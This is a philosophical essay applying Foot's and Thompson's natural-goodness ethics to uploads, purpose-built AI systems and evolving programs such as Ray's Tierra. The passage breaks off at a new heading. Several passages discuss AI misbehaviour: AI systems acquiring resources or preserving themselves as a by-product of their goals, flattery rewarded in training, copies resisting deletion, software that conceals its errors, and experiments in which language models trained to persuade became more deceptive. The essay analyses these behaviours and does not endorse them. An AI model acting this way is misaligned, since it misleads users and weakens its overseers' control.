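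Thompson would also deny that likeness is enough, as his examples of the swamp creature and the cells in the lake showed. But an upload comes from a human being. So do the laboratory cells in the flask, which are still human even though they live differently from any cell in a body. An upload that remembers its childhood, grieves for its parents and keeps its promises seems to have at least as good a claim to be human, though Thompson's account doesn't entail that it is.

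If an upload is a human being, then by Thompson's rule it is among the most severely maimed there have ever been, because the human being has a heart and two legs and the upload has neither. Foot's followers can accept this odd result, because Hursthouse does not consider organs when judging whether someone is a good human being. An upload could therefore be badly maimed and still be just and brave.

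Sunday Grève's view raises a similar problem. On this view, each part of a form of life gets its nature from the whole, so a dog's fear is not an imperfect version of human fear. Young children and people with certain disabilities, however, do show human patterns of activity imperfectly. An upload that never sleeps or gets hungry could be like the dog or like the child. Listing its differences from us won't settle which, since we count a difference as an imperfection only if we already place the upload under the human form. Its origin supports placing it there, at least while it lives among people who knew it. After many generations of copying and editing, its descendants would be as hard to place as the software workers halfway through their change.

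### An AI built for a purpose

An AI system built to write code already has one standard, since it can be a good or bad coding assistant just as a hygrometer can be a good or bad hygrometer. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that such systems have only the ends that people impose on them. Aristotle held that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes and that artefacts do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Likewise, silicon conducts electricity by nature, but an AI system pursues its objectives because of how people designed, trained and deployed it.

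Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain behaviour that looks like self-interest. Something is hypothetically necessary when a given end requires it. A bed has to be stable and roughly level, although wood has no tendency of its own to become a place to sleep. Similarly, if people train a system to carry out long projects and then run it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to complete them, even if nobody mentioned resources. Self-preservation can arise in the same way.

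This closely resembles Foot's Aristotelian necessity, except that a deer's speed serves the deer's own end. An AI system's efforts to keep running therefore don't show that it has a life to preserve, because its makers' purpose would explain those efforts equally well.

That purpose may not amount to a single standard. Fourie points out that people impose ends at several levels, and that these ends can conflict. A system that flatters people might score well in training and please the company that sells it, but let down users who needed an honest answer. Whether we call the system good then depends on whose purpose we have in mind, which is not the case when we evaluate an owl.

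Thompson's test is harder to apply to a trained system than to a carburettor, because nobody writes out the steps by which the system reaches an answer. Researchers have to discover them, much as physiologists discovered what kidneys do. The steps still belong to a technique, even though having to discover them makes them look like part of an unrecognised life form. For a technique, Thompson requires only that somebody has made some of the judgments that belong together. The makers have judged that the system answers questions, and the undiscovered steps serve that end. A system with a stable organisation that served nothing anyone had in mind would be a better candidate for a life form.

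The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler hold that even some artefacts have a good of their own. Their argument starts from plants and bacteria. Flowers make nectar today because nectar attracted pollinators to their ancestors, and Basl and Sandler take this to show that making nectar has an end. A thing whose parts have ends in this way is goal-directed, and whatever helps or hinders it in reaching its goals is good or bad for it. The same reasoning covers organisms that biologists build in a laboratory, but it also covers cars and thermostats, because people selected their parts for what they do. Basl and Sandler find no relevant difference between the organisms and the thermostats, so they accept that thermostats have a good of their own too.

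Basl and Sandler use two examples to answer the obvious objection that a thermostat's goals derive from ours. They imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician. The parents' intentions explain why the child has this goal, but the goal is still the child's. Similarly, people bred some dogs to catch rats, but a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as inconvenient for its owner.

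These examples give less support than they seem to for the idea that an AI system has a good of its own. The child wants to play music, and dogs came from animals that had a way of living before people bred them. The examples show that a thing can serve somebody else's purpose and still have a good of its own, so we shouldn't rule this out for an AI system just because a company built it, but they don't show that serving a purpose gives a thing such a good.

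Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, challenges Basl and Sandler's reliance on selection and examines an alternative based on how organisms maintain themselves. *Organism and Artifact?* defends a self-maintenance account for "Paley organisms", living things that were designed and did not evolve. The disagreement matters for digital descendants because, by Basl and Sandler's reasoning, whatever competition selects for becomes one of a system's goals. Concealing errors would then be part of the software workers' good just because the scheduler had favoured it. Foot and Thompson can't accept this, since they deny that a history of selection sets the standard.

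### A population that nobody designed in detail

Some artefacts might turn into organisms. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* imagines a spaceship full of self-copying robots that people send to the asteroid belt to bring back minerals. Some of the robots stay behind and build new colonies from what they find, and these colonies produce queens that start more colonies. After decades, the robots have changed in ways their programmers never expected. The essay compares them to a mould or an ant colony rather than to a virus, because a mould can thrive or fail to thrive.

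Thompson's remark about the pink fur supports this possibility. Just as a creator's plans don't determine what an animal's parts are for, a mining company's plans need not determine what a robot's parts are for.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a much simpler but real population. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra, in which short programs compete for memory and processing time. He wanted to create life in a computer, not just imitate it, and he counted a system as living if it replicates itself and can evolve in an open-ended way.

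Ray wrote the ancestor program himself. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself, as follows:

1. It found the patterns that marked its own beginning and end, and subtracted one position from the other to get its size.
2. It obtained a free block of memory of that size.
3. It called its copying routine, which copied the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It divided, which gave the new program a processor of its own.

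The memory held 60,000 instructions, and about 375 programs of this size, with their unfinished offspring, filled 80 per cent of it. From then on, a part of the system Ray called the reaper removed programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. The system also occasionally changed instructions at random, so copies could differ from their originals.

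One such change produced a parasite. Instruction 42 was part of the pattern that marked the start of the copying routine, and changing a single bit turned this pattern into the one that marked the end of the program. The changed program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying routine, so it could not multiply alone. But Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code, though not to overwrite it. When the 45-instruction program searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's and used that. It did not harm the neighbour directly, but the two competed for space and time.

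Hosts that resisted parasites then appeared. A 45-instruction parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely, but when Ray placed it between two programs of a certain 79-instruction type, it multiplied a little and soon died out. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite overcame this resistance. There were also hyper-parasites. When a parasite tried to use their copying routine, they took over its processor and made it copy them instead.

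Did the programs in Tierra have life forms? Gecow warns that makers of artificial life usually assume its basic properties, so their experiments can't show where those properties come from. This is true of Tierra, since Ray supplied the reaper, the random changes and the boundaries between programs. But he did not supply the parasite's way of multiplying. "The parasite runs its host's copying routine in order to copy itself" was true before he or anyone else had thought of it, which by Thompson's test counts against calling this way of multiplying a technique.

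It doesn't follow that the parasite was an organism, because processes such as rusting can also happen unnoticed, and they are not the activities of a living thing. A Tierran program also did very little apart from copying itself, and as Moosavi's account showed, we can't assume that copying is good for a program. Tierra is therefore a weak case of a life form, perhaps about as weak as a virus. A population with more varied activities that depended on one another would be a stronger case.

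### Is the parasite defective?

If we grant that Tierran programs had life forms, we can ask whether "the parasite lacks a copying routine" states a defect. The answer depends on what such a program needs to live in its characteristic way, rather than on its fitness. Ray found the parasite a better competitor than its host, so it is not defective in fitness terms.

Thompson draws a comparison from botany. Botany textbooks describe photosynthesis as characteristic of flowering plants, and the exceptions they mention are kinds such as field dodder, which takes its food from other plants instead. They don't mention an albino marigold seedling, which can't photosynthesise either, because it is a marigold in which something has gone wrong.

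The 51-instruction parasite resembles the dodder. Its line had multiplied for many generations by using other programs' routines, and it could use even the hosts that resisted its ancestors. A copying routine of its own would have added 30-odd instructions to copy each time and been useless while hosts were near. The parasite could not multiply without hosts, but neither can a tapeworm, and Thompson includes an organism's usual surroundings in the description of its life form.

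The first 45-instruction program is harder to judge. Its mother was clearly a defective member of the ancestor's kind, since it measured itself wrongly and failed to copy nearly half of its code. The offspring, like the albino seedling, lacked something that its kind had always used to multiply. Yet it had the same instructions as its descendants and could multiply as they did once it had a neighbour. If we call it defective and its descendants sound, we have to say that the difference lay in the way of living that had become established around them. Woodcock found the same oddity in the case of the first meerkat sentinels.

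Perhaps the first parasite was defective and lucky. Nothing in it was there in order to exploit a host. Its search for a copying routine was left over from the ancestor, and it reached a neighbour's routine only because its own was missing. Later, "the parasite uses its host's routine" described how a whole line of programs lived, and lacking a routine was no longer a defect. Someone who denies that Tierran programs have life forms will find this needlessly complicated. For them, the parasite lacks a copying routine in the way a bicycle lacks an engine, which doesn't show that it is defective.

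### Copies, forks and mergers

We also need to know what counts as one individual, because Thompson's rule yields a judgment about "this S". Growth, reproduction, injury and death happen to individuals, and they would take different forms in the three cases.

| | An uploaded human mind | An AI built for a purpose | An undesigned population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Learning and maturing as a person does | Training or new parts that improve its work | The steps that bring a new copy to working order |
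| Reproduction | Unclear, since a copy is a second adult and not a child | None of its own; its makers produce another | Copying, if this is how the kind continues |
| Injury | Loss of memory, judgment or other human capacities | Damage that makes it less useful | Damage to something the kind needs for its way of living |
| Death | The end of the person's activity, with no prospect of resuming it | Breakdown or retirement, and "death" only as a metaphor | The end of the activities by which the kind lives, even if the code remains |

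In Tierra, a program could die without its code being destroyed. The reaper took away the program's memory rights and its turns at the processor, but left its instructions in place until something overwrote them. An upload's stored backup that isn't running seems more like a frozen embryo than a corpse because it could still go on to live a human life, though this is little comfort if nobody will ever run it.

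Copying, like cell division, could be either reproduction or growth. Suppose an AI system starts a thousand copies of itself to search an archive, collects their findings and deletes them. If each copy is an organism, a thousand organisms have died, but if the copies are more like skin cells, one organism has grown and shrunk, and no organism has died. To decide which description is right, we would have to know how such systems generally live, and in particular whether their copies usually go on to separate lives. Inspecting the copies wouldn't help, since they would be bit-for-bit the same on either description. A copy that resisted deletion and carried on searching would be like a tumour if copying is growth, and like an animal escaping from a trap if copying is reproduction.

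Forking, in which one program becomes two that then develop separately, is most troubling for uploads. Foot thought that human beings need promises, and a promise binds a particular person. Suppose Anna uploads herself, promises to repay a loan and then forks. Both of her successors remember making the promise. Does each owe the full amount, or half? If only one pays and they later merge their memories, the merged upload will remember both keeping the promise and breaking it. Human beings have never needed a rule for this. An upload that forked once might still be a human being in an extraordinary situation, but a population whose members forked and merged every day would not be living as the human being lives, and would have a much weaker claim to our life form.

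Difficulty in counting individuals doesn't show that they have no life form. A stand of aspens can share one root system, so we can count it as one plant or as hundreds, but we can still say many true things about how the aspen lives. A similar puzzle arises in Tierra when a hyper-parasite captures a parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. If the parasite is the block of code, it has lost its processor, but if it is the processor, it has changed kinds in the middle of its life. Ray's description of how hyper-parasites multiply is true either way, but we can't say whether this particular parasite has been injured until we decide whether it is the code or the processor.

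Having the same code also does not guarantee having the same life form. Thompson imagines two plant species that evolved separately, one in the Arctic and one in Brazil, but have physically identical seeds. One grows low and creeping with red flowers and the other grows tall with white flowers, entirely because of differences in soil and climate. Two copies of one program that ran in different surroundings could likewise belong to different life forms, and a trait that was sound in one copy could be a defect in the other.

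## Rational life forms with different standards

Many digital descendants would act for reasons, which the parasites in Tierra could not do. An upload could decide to repay a loan, and an AI system might consider whether to report a mistake. Foot's theory implies that if such beings had life forms of their own, what counts as a good reason for us might not count as one for them. This makes the theory more radical than her everyday examples of deer and promises suggest.

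The idea comes from a comparison with eyesight. A house cat with healthy eyes can't see a tomato ripening, but a person who can't see it has defective colour vision. *The Representation of Life* explains that good eyesight is a different thing in different kinds of animal, and that the reason isn't just that cats take no interest in tomatoes. Thompson takes Foot to treat practical reason as one more faculty, alongside sight, hearing and memory. So if there are other kinds of reasoning animal, their practical reason may differ from ours, and what is irrational in one kind may be sound in another.

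### Three levels of Foot's theory

In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson complains that Foot's critics mix up different kinds of claims, and he admits that her own presentation encourages this. He separates three levels, which he calls logical, local and substantive, and each depends on the one before it.

The logical level concerns what is possible for living things in general. Practical reason can belong to a life form as wings belong to the dove. Such a life form is a rational life form, and a member that never develops the capacity is defective, as a cat born blind is. Thompson thinks surprisingly many philosophers are committed to denying this, though it may sound like a platitude. They treat reasoning as a practice, like money and banking, which the same animal species could lack, then acquire and later lose again. Thompson answers that we should distinguish human history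 from natural history. Finnish and Old Irish are products of human history, but the power to learn a language came from evolution and is part of how human beings live.

Thompson then asks what all rational life forms must have in common, and finds very little. A practical reasoner must at least be able to reason about means, doing A because it thinks A will help it do B, and B because it thinks B will help it do C. Perhaps some kinds of creature reason only in this way. In other kinds, an individual might do A because it promised Jones that it would, with no further aim. The life form determines which of these ways of reasoning are sound.

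Foot therefore has to reject two claims. One is that reasoning about means is the only practical reasoning any creature could do. The other is Kant's claim that any creature that reasons about what to do must also be able to test its actions against a universal law. Thompson considers these claims equally strong because both are about every possible reasoner, not just humans.

At the local level, the claim is that human beings characteristically act on some thoughts that aren't about means. Someone could accept everything at the logical level and still deny this, holding that humans happen to reason only about means. Foot can reply that we call other people's choices foolish or reasonable, and advise them for or against a course of action, without first studying their aims closely. Once we accept that such judgments could be true of some creature, there is nothing mysterious about their being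 true of us, and she can ask what reason we have to think they are false.

Foot had once denied part of this. In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), she compared morality with etiquette, which gives you no reason to do anything unless you care about good manners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is a villain but not inconsistent. She still held that everyone has reason to look after their own interests, whatever they want. By the standards of her later theory, this was a fair description of a possible kind of reasoner, but she was wrong to think it described human beings.

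The substantive level concerns which non-instrumental reasons human beings have. Foot believes that a human being who reasons well acts on considerations of justice, benevolence and prudence, even when these conflict with other aims. The traditional immoralists disagree with her only at this level. They accept that human beings have reasons that don't depend on what they happen to want, but they have a different idea of what those reasons are.

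### Humean, Hobbesian and Calliclean species

Thompson names three alternatives to our form after people whose theories would be true of them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) held that reason serves the passions and can't set our aims. Members of a Humean species would get their aims from appetite and use thought to work out how to achieve them. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) based moral rules on each person's interest in staying alive and at peace. Members of a Hobbesian species would reason only about means and their own long-term good. Callicles, a character in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, says that by nature the stronger should have more than the weaker, and that ordinary justice is a convention the weak majority uses to restrain the strong.

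An unenforceable debt shows how these life forms differ. Thompson doesn't describe the Calliclean form in detail, so the last row of the table is based on Plato's character Callicles.

| Life form | What counts as a reason without serving a further aim | Repaying a loan that nobody can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Human, as Foot sees it | Justice, benevolence and prudence, among others | The promise is a reason to repay |
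| Humean | Nothing | A reason only if repaying serves something the borrower wants |
| Hobbesian | The individual's own long-term good | A reason only if repaying is in the borrower's interest |
| Calliclean | Superior strength | No reason, if the lender is weaker |

The Humean and Hobbesian borrowers may look alike, but if they don't care about next winter, only the Hobbesian borrower still has a reason to protect its credit for it.

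Thompson accepts the consequence in *Apprehending Human Form*. Foot, Hursthouse and Anscombe insist that an unjust human being is "twisted and unsound", but he thinks they should "confess to immoralism about the Martians". Justice may have no place in the way Martians live, even if they think and talk as objectively as we do. We have no more insight into what would be a reason for a Martian than into what would be good eyesight for one. An AI system with its own life form would be in the same position as the Martians. An AI system without one might look superficially like a Humean creature, since it too would work out means to ends it hadn't reached by reasoning. But a Humean creature gets its ends from its own appetites, while on Fourie's account an AI system gets them from people.

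Thompson sees no obstacle to a Humean species. He is less confident about the others and twice adds a proviso, once in the words "if indeed the Hobbesian and Calliclean forms really are coherent", but he doesn't explain his doubt. One difficulty with the Calliclean form is that it's unclear what the weaker members are supposed to think. If they too regard another's strength as a reason to hand over their goods, the species has a rule about who is entitled to what, which is already a harsh kind of justice. If they don't, "strength is a reason" describes how the strong members think, not how the species reasons.

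It is harder to see what is wrong with the Hobbesian form. Perhaps creatures could never learn a language from one another if they told the truth only when it benefited them. But a Humean species would have this problem just as much, and Thompson accepts that form without hesitation.

### The rational wolf

John McDowell, Thompson's colleague at Pittsburgh, doubted that facts about a species could give a reasoning creature any reasons. He illustrated this with a story in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), which *Moral Natural Norms* (Deligiorgi 2019) quotes at length. Some wolves acquire reason, by which McDowell means the power of speech and a grasp of what counts as a reason for what. One wolf, now able to consider alternatives to what instinct prompts him to do, wonders whether to idle through the hunt and still grab a share of the prey. Someone tells him, truthfully, that wolves need to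 pool their energies for their way of hunting to work. McDowell asks why this should impress the wolf.

A rational wolf can accept the whole natural history of wolves, including the fact that the hunt would fail if every wolf idled, and still ask why he should join today's hunt. Foot's free-riding wolf couldn't ask this, so she could simply call it defective. McDowell concludes that once animals can reason, the nature of their species no longer has unquestioned authority over what each of them does.

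In *Natural Goodness*, Foot answers that "why should I?" can mean two things. The wolf may be asking why idling would be acting badly, and then we can explain what it does to the hunt. Or he may be asking why he should act well at all, which Foot thinks isn't a real question, because acting well and acting on good reasons are the same thing. The wolf can agree that it makes no sense to ask for a reason to do what he has good reason to do. But he doubts that the needs of wolves determine what he has good reason to do, and Foot's reply assumes that they do. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist* argues more generally that naturalists who emphasise the objective norms of a species fail to show how those norms are practical from the point of view of someone deliberating.

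McDowell's own solution is what he calls second nature, the habits of thought and feeling that we acquire through upbringing. A good upbringing teaches us to recognize reasons. A well-brought-up wolf who noticed that the others were running while he rested would see that as a reason to run, without needing to derive it from the needs of wolves. On Deligiorgi's reading, McDowell thinks such norms have authority over us within a culture or way of life that they help constitute. This suggests that good reasoning might vary from one culture to another. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* tries to avoid this result by distinguishing ethical outlooks, which vary, from phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which it argues stays the same when outlooks change.

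Thompson thinks McDowell misreads Foot as trying to justify ethics from outside. If she were, he argues, she would have to rule out the Hobbesian and Calliclean species, but her theory leaves room for them. So Thompson doesn't have to offer the wolf facts about hunting. If fairness to the pack belongs to the way rational wolves reason, the wolf's reason to run is that the others are running, and he reasons badly if he can't see it. If rational wolves are Humean, we can only warn him about what the others may do to him, and if he doesn't mind that either, we have nothing to add.

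Thompson and McDowell therefore agree that the wolf needs no proof from natural history. They differ over what makes the wolf's upbringing sound. For Thompson, upbringing is how an animal of a certain kind comes to grasp what is true for its kind, so the life form determines which upbringings are sound. He acknowledges that explaining the role of local customs is a very difficult problem.

McDowell's story is also a problem for Thompson, because it is about the first wolves to reason. Thompson holds that an individual can't think if its life form has no place for thinking, just as someone who has never learned any method of calculation can't be doing long division, whatever marks they make on paper. So if a wolf reasons, he must belong to a rational life form. But nobody could yet say how members of that form reason, since hardly any of them have done so. The same difficulty arose with the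 first meerkat sentinel, and it would arise for the first AI systems to reason on their own account.

### Knowing our form from inside

If we learned about the human life form only as the jellyfish expert learned about the umbrella jelly, by observation, then Foot would have made ethics a branch of biology. Thompson argues that we have another way of knowing about our own form:

1. You can know without observing yourself that you are in pain, or hungry, or what you are doing on purpose.
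2. Pain, hunger and intentional action are not private peculiarities, like a scar on the forehead. An individual can have them only if its life form includes the capacity for them.
3. So by reflecting on your own case, you can know that your life form includes these capacities, without studying anybody else.

A Martian with a telescope could learn the same things by watching us. In Thompson's words, there would be two forms of knowledge, "but not two things known".

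His example of intentional action is more important for ethics. Suppose you get up from the kitchen table with a camera and say that you are taking it upstairs to put it away. You know what you are doing, though there has been almost nothing to observe yet. You could be wrong if, for example, you are confused about which house you are in and it has only one floor. But when you are right, your idea of what you are doing is part of what makes it that action. Thompson suggests that ethical knowledge might work in a similar way. Human beings treat a promise, or the fact that something would injure a stranger, as a reason, and their doing so is part of what makes human life a kind of life in which these things are reasons.

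The three steps alone show which capacities human beings have, but not when someone is using them well. People can also treat a stranger's accent as a reason to overcharge him, and reflection would reveal this capacity just as easily. Thompson claims only to have made an opening for Foot's view, "however narrow it may be", and says that the positive account would take another essay or a treatise.

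In the camera example, your belief about what you are doing is false if the house has no upstairs, whatever you think. It isn't clear what could make our confidence in justice false in the same way. A Martian observer could check whether human beings act on considerations of justice, but probably not whether they are right to.

Thompson concludes in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* that no such check is available at the most basic level. Foot often seems to justify justice by explaining what promises do for us, but Thompson thinks she should have emphasized more how far our thoughts about justice are self-validating. He compares them to what Kant called the "fact of reason", our awareness of the moral law, which Kant thought we couldn't derive from anything more basic. For Foot, as for McDowell, confidence in justice must "at a certain level, be groundless".

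This doesn't make the confidence arbitrary. If someone asks why pain is a reason to take your hand off the stove, you soon run out of things to say, but that doesn't show that pain is no reason. It doesn't make anyone infallible either. Thompson says that our practical judgments have the status he describes only if our understanding has developed well, which he calls improbable. To judge whether it has, we have to use those same practical judgments, which each of us formed through upbringing and reflection.

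Callicles would object that society trains the strong from youth to think they have reason to be just. In Thompson's image, he regards the just person as a human bonsai. Foot's appeal to how we ordinarily talk has little force against him, because he can explain why we talk that way. But his belief that the strong would be better off without their training is also a practical judgment, and he has no more proof of it than Foot has of hers.

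### Would a ruthless species be right about itself?

Suppose the members of some species treat another's weakness as a reason to take what the other has. They see weakness as we see a debt, as something that calls for a certain response, and not as a chance to get rich. If treating justice as a reason helps make it one for us, the same should hold for weakness in their case. The objection is that an argument that works equally well for both species can't support justice.

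Thompson accepts the parallel. On his view, Hobbesians and Callicleans, if there could be such creatures, would stand to their own basic reasons just as we stand to justice. He therefore can't offer self-validation as evidence that justice is better than ruthlessness. The possibility of ruthless Martians needn't make us doubt that we have reason to be just, any more than the possibility of creatures that see ultraviolet light makes us doubt our own eyesight. But Thompson's account doesn't show that any intelligent stranger would have a reason not to rob us.

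A ruthless population couldn't validate its habits in this way if its members were human. The Mafia's customs, for example, don't change the standard for human reasoning. The same would be true of uploads as long as they shared our life form. If a million uploads came to see weakness as an invitation, they would all be defective human reasoners by Thompson's rule. Thompson similarly argues that human history, however bloody, doesn't refute the claim that justice belongs to human practical reason, just as the deaths of most umbrella jelly eggs don't refute the monograph's description of the species.

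But if a whole population can reason badly, then a population that robs its weaker members might be a ruthless species or a just species that has been damaged. The members couldn't tell which from their own judgment, since ruthlessness would seem obviously right to them either way. Thompson doesn't offer a test that an outsider could use.

Foot's Aristotelian necessities may be more useful here than Thompson allows. A species' way of reasoning has to fit the rest of how it lives. If ruthless creatures had to hunt in groups and raise their young together for twenty years, robbing the weak would wreck much of what they did, and an observer could point this out without assuming any human idea of justice. Either the species' reasoning would be defective by the standard of its own needs, or it would not live as we supposed.

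Intelligent creatures that lived like octopuses, which mostly hunt alone and don't bring up their young, might not depend on one another as we do. The same could be true of some digital descendants. Promises matter to us because we depend on other people, but a program that could run a hundred copies of itself whenever it needed help would have less use for promises, at least while the copies agreed with one another. So the necessities rule out some ruthless species, but they don't guarantee that every rational life form's standards will include justice.

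### Does reason set limits of its own?

Kantians hold that moral requirements apply to rational beings as such, so they reject the idea that sound reasoning varies with the species. If they are right, the members of a Calliclean species would reason badly, and so would any digital descendants that competition had made ruthless.

Deligiorgi argues for this side, starting from McDowell's story of the rational wolf. She thinks it shows that what is good for a kind can differ from what an individual ought to do. We can learn from natural history what human beings need, and this gives our practical reasoning something to work on. But a moral "ought" can go against anyone's interests, so Deligiorgi thinks its authority can't come from interests, even those of the whole species. Kant could accept that there is natural goodness, but he would class it with happiness, as the wrong kind of good to be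 the basis of morality.

On Deligiorgi's reading of Kant, moral reasons get their authority from their form, because they hold for all rational beings. A person deciding what to do checks whether their reason could be a law for everyone. Deligiorgi therefore finds it unsatisfactory that Thompson leaves open what practical reasoning might be like in other creatures. She allows that Thompson's account may be a good one of "ought" in general, but she doesn't think it explains the moral "ought".

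Kantians can also raise the wolf's question about the immoralist species. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian whom Deligiorgi quotes, says that reflective creatures can always question their beliefs and motives. If that is true of every rational creature, a Calliclean can ask why strength should count. Telling him that Callicleans reason this way would persuade him no more than facts about hunting persuaded the wolf. It then seems that only a standard independent of his species could satisfy him.

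Foot's side can reply that the Calliclean must use some considerations when he thinks about his question, and on Thompson's view these will be the ones that count in his form of life. Every reasoner may be able to ask "why should I?", but they need not all reach the same answer. The Kantian also has to show that a creature which can work out how to get what it wants must be able to ask whether its reasons could be a law for all. Thompson does accept a universal requirement, that every practical reasoner must be able to reason about means, but he sees no argument from this to justice.

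One of Foot's own arguments may help the Kantians, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn persuaded her that reason can't consist merely in satisfying our preferences efficiently. If it did, people with cruel desires would be rationally required to pursue them well, which fits badly with the idea that rationality is a sort of master virtue. If Quinn's point is about human reason, Foot can use it and still allow for Humean species. But if it is about what reason is, then a Humean species has only cunning, not reason, and the logical level of her theory is wrong. Her followers have to say that reason is a master virtue in us and merely a skill in Humean creatures. This is consistent, but it makes it less clear why we should call both reason.

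Asking whom moral judgments are meant to cover doesn't settle the matter. Thompson observes that philosophers rarely raise this question. In Foot's trolley problem, for example, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and you can divert it to a track with one person on it. Someone who judges that you may divert it could be speaking for modern Western societies, for human beings or for Martians as well. Thompson thinks that such a judgment can extend at most to everyone who shares our life form, while a Kantian thinks that it extends to anyone who can reason. Ordinary moral experience doesn't decide between them. When you see that a stranger is about to be hurt, you see a reason to help, but you don't see which other creatures would have the same reason.

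Both sides eventually appeal to a fact of reason. Deligiorgi says Kant offers no further ground for his, and Thompson says much the same about our confidence in justice. They disagree about whether the fact belongs to reason in general or only to human reason, and neither side can settle this by deriving its version from something more basic. A detailed description of a Calliclean species might help, if it showed the members giving one another reasons and not just pushing one another around. Thompson doesn't attempt one. If nobody could provide one, the Kantian position would be much stronger, though Kantians would still have to explain what is wrong with the idea of a Humean species.

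## Does natural goodness approve whatever wins?

A Calliclean species matters here because competition among digital descendants might produce one. Suppose variants that rob the weak gain more resources than variants that don't, until nearly the whole population consists of robbers. Foot's theory then seems to oblige us to call robbery good in them. This is the endorsement objection, the charge that under natural-goodness ethics, any trait that selection makes characteristic of a life form is good in it.

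### The objection in steps

1. What is good or defective in a living thing depends on its life form.
2. Digital descendants have life forms of their own.
3. Competitive selection determines what belongs to those life forms.
4. Competitive selection favours some traits that we call vices, such as deceit and ruthlessness.
5. So deceit and ruthlessness are good in digital descendants.

Odenbaugh made a similar argument about evolved vices, but Foot's followers could reply that justice already belonged to the human life form, so a disposition to cheat was a flaw in human beings however it arose. They lack that reply here, because justice might never have belonged to the life form of a software population that had competed from the beginning.

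The objection applies only to populations of digital descendants that have changed so much, or developed with so little design, that they have a life form of their own. Uploads that share the human life form would be judged by the human standard, and an AI system that has only its makers' purposes to meet has no life form.

The premise about what selection determines can mean that selection affects which ways of living come to exist, or that every trait becomes part of the standard once selection has made it common. The first is certainly true. Without selection there would be no owls, and so no standard of eyesight for owls. The second doesn't follow from the first, and Thompson's three-legged armadillos and the mice that carry the t haplotype both count against it. To be part of the standard, a trait has to play a part in how the kind lives. If the software workers that concealed their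 errors ever became sound, it was because the others had begun to test all the code they received.

This correction narrows the conclusion to the claim that some traits we call vices would be good in digital descendants whose way of living had come to depend on them. Most of Foot's critics will still find that hard to accept.

### Three different conclusions

A critic who complains that the theory "approves" of such traits could have any of these claims in mind:

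- The trait is good in the individual that has it.
- The life form to which the trait belongs is good.
- Somebody has reason to bring the trait or the life form about.

A cuckoo chick that hatches in a reed warbler's nest pushes the warbler's eggs over the side. A chick too weak to do this is a defective cuckoo, so the strength to do it is good in a cuckoo. The premises support only conclusions of this kind, about what is good in the individual.

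To call the cuckoo a good life form, we would need a standard for life forms, and Geach's point about grammar explains why the premises don't contain one. In "good cuckoo", as in "good hygrometer", the noun determines what we look for. But there is no natural history of life forms in general, so "life form" gives us no standard by which the cuckoo could fall short.

It also doesn't follow that anyone should want more cuckoos. On Foot's view, what counts as a reason for human beings depends on the human life form, and the cuckoo's soundness gives a warden no reason to stop protecting the warblers. An engineer who could start a competition that would end in a population of robbers also has to decide as a human being. The fact that the robbers would be sound members of their kind is no reason to start it, and the harm to their victims is a reason not to.

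If the descendants act for reasons, though, they themselves would have reason to rob the weak if doing so belonged to their practical reason. Thompson accepts as much about Martians. Foot can't avoid this conclusion by saying that the robbers would merely think they had a reason, because her only standard for their reasoning is their own life form.

This also makes the cuckoo example less reassuring than it looks. Since Foot took moral goodness to be natural goodness of the will, a robber whose will was sound by the standard of a ruthless life form would seem to be morally good. Her followers can reply, as Thompson thinks, that our moral judgments apply only to those who share our life form, so we shouldn't call the robber "morally good". But this mostly changes the term we use, since we still couldn't say that the robber reasons badly.

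### Do vices win?

Whether competition favours vices is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it on language models. The experiments are relevant even if no language model has a life form, because they bear on a premise about what selection favours.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They used the same procedure for all three:

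1. The model wrote two versions of a message, such as two sales pitches for one product.
2. Twenty simulated people, each a language model playing a different character, chose the version they preferred.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority chose and discarded the other.

In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Even models explicitly told to stay truthful became more deceptive. A separate model checked messages about new products, candidates and news stories, and the table gives the percentage in which it found a falsehood.

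| Falsehoods in | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Campaign messages | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

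Both models' campaign messages also became more populist, and their social media posts more often encouraged unsafe behaviour. Across all the measures, 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model showed an increase.

The increases are smaller than they sound in El and Zou's abstract. The reported 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. El and Zou also pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The gain in persuasiveness seems real, since human participants preferred a trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

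The objection also holds only if the deceit helped the models win, and the evidence for that is mixed. On social media, the trained versions of Llama won between 52 and 53 per cent of choices against the untrained version while posting less disinformation. In sales, the version of Qwen trained only on winning pitches misrepresented products more than 1.5 times as often as before, yet it won just 50.08 per cent of choices.

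### Traits that spread without helping

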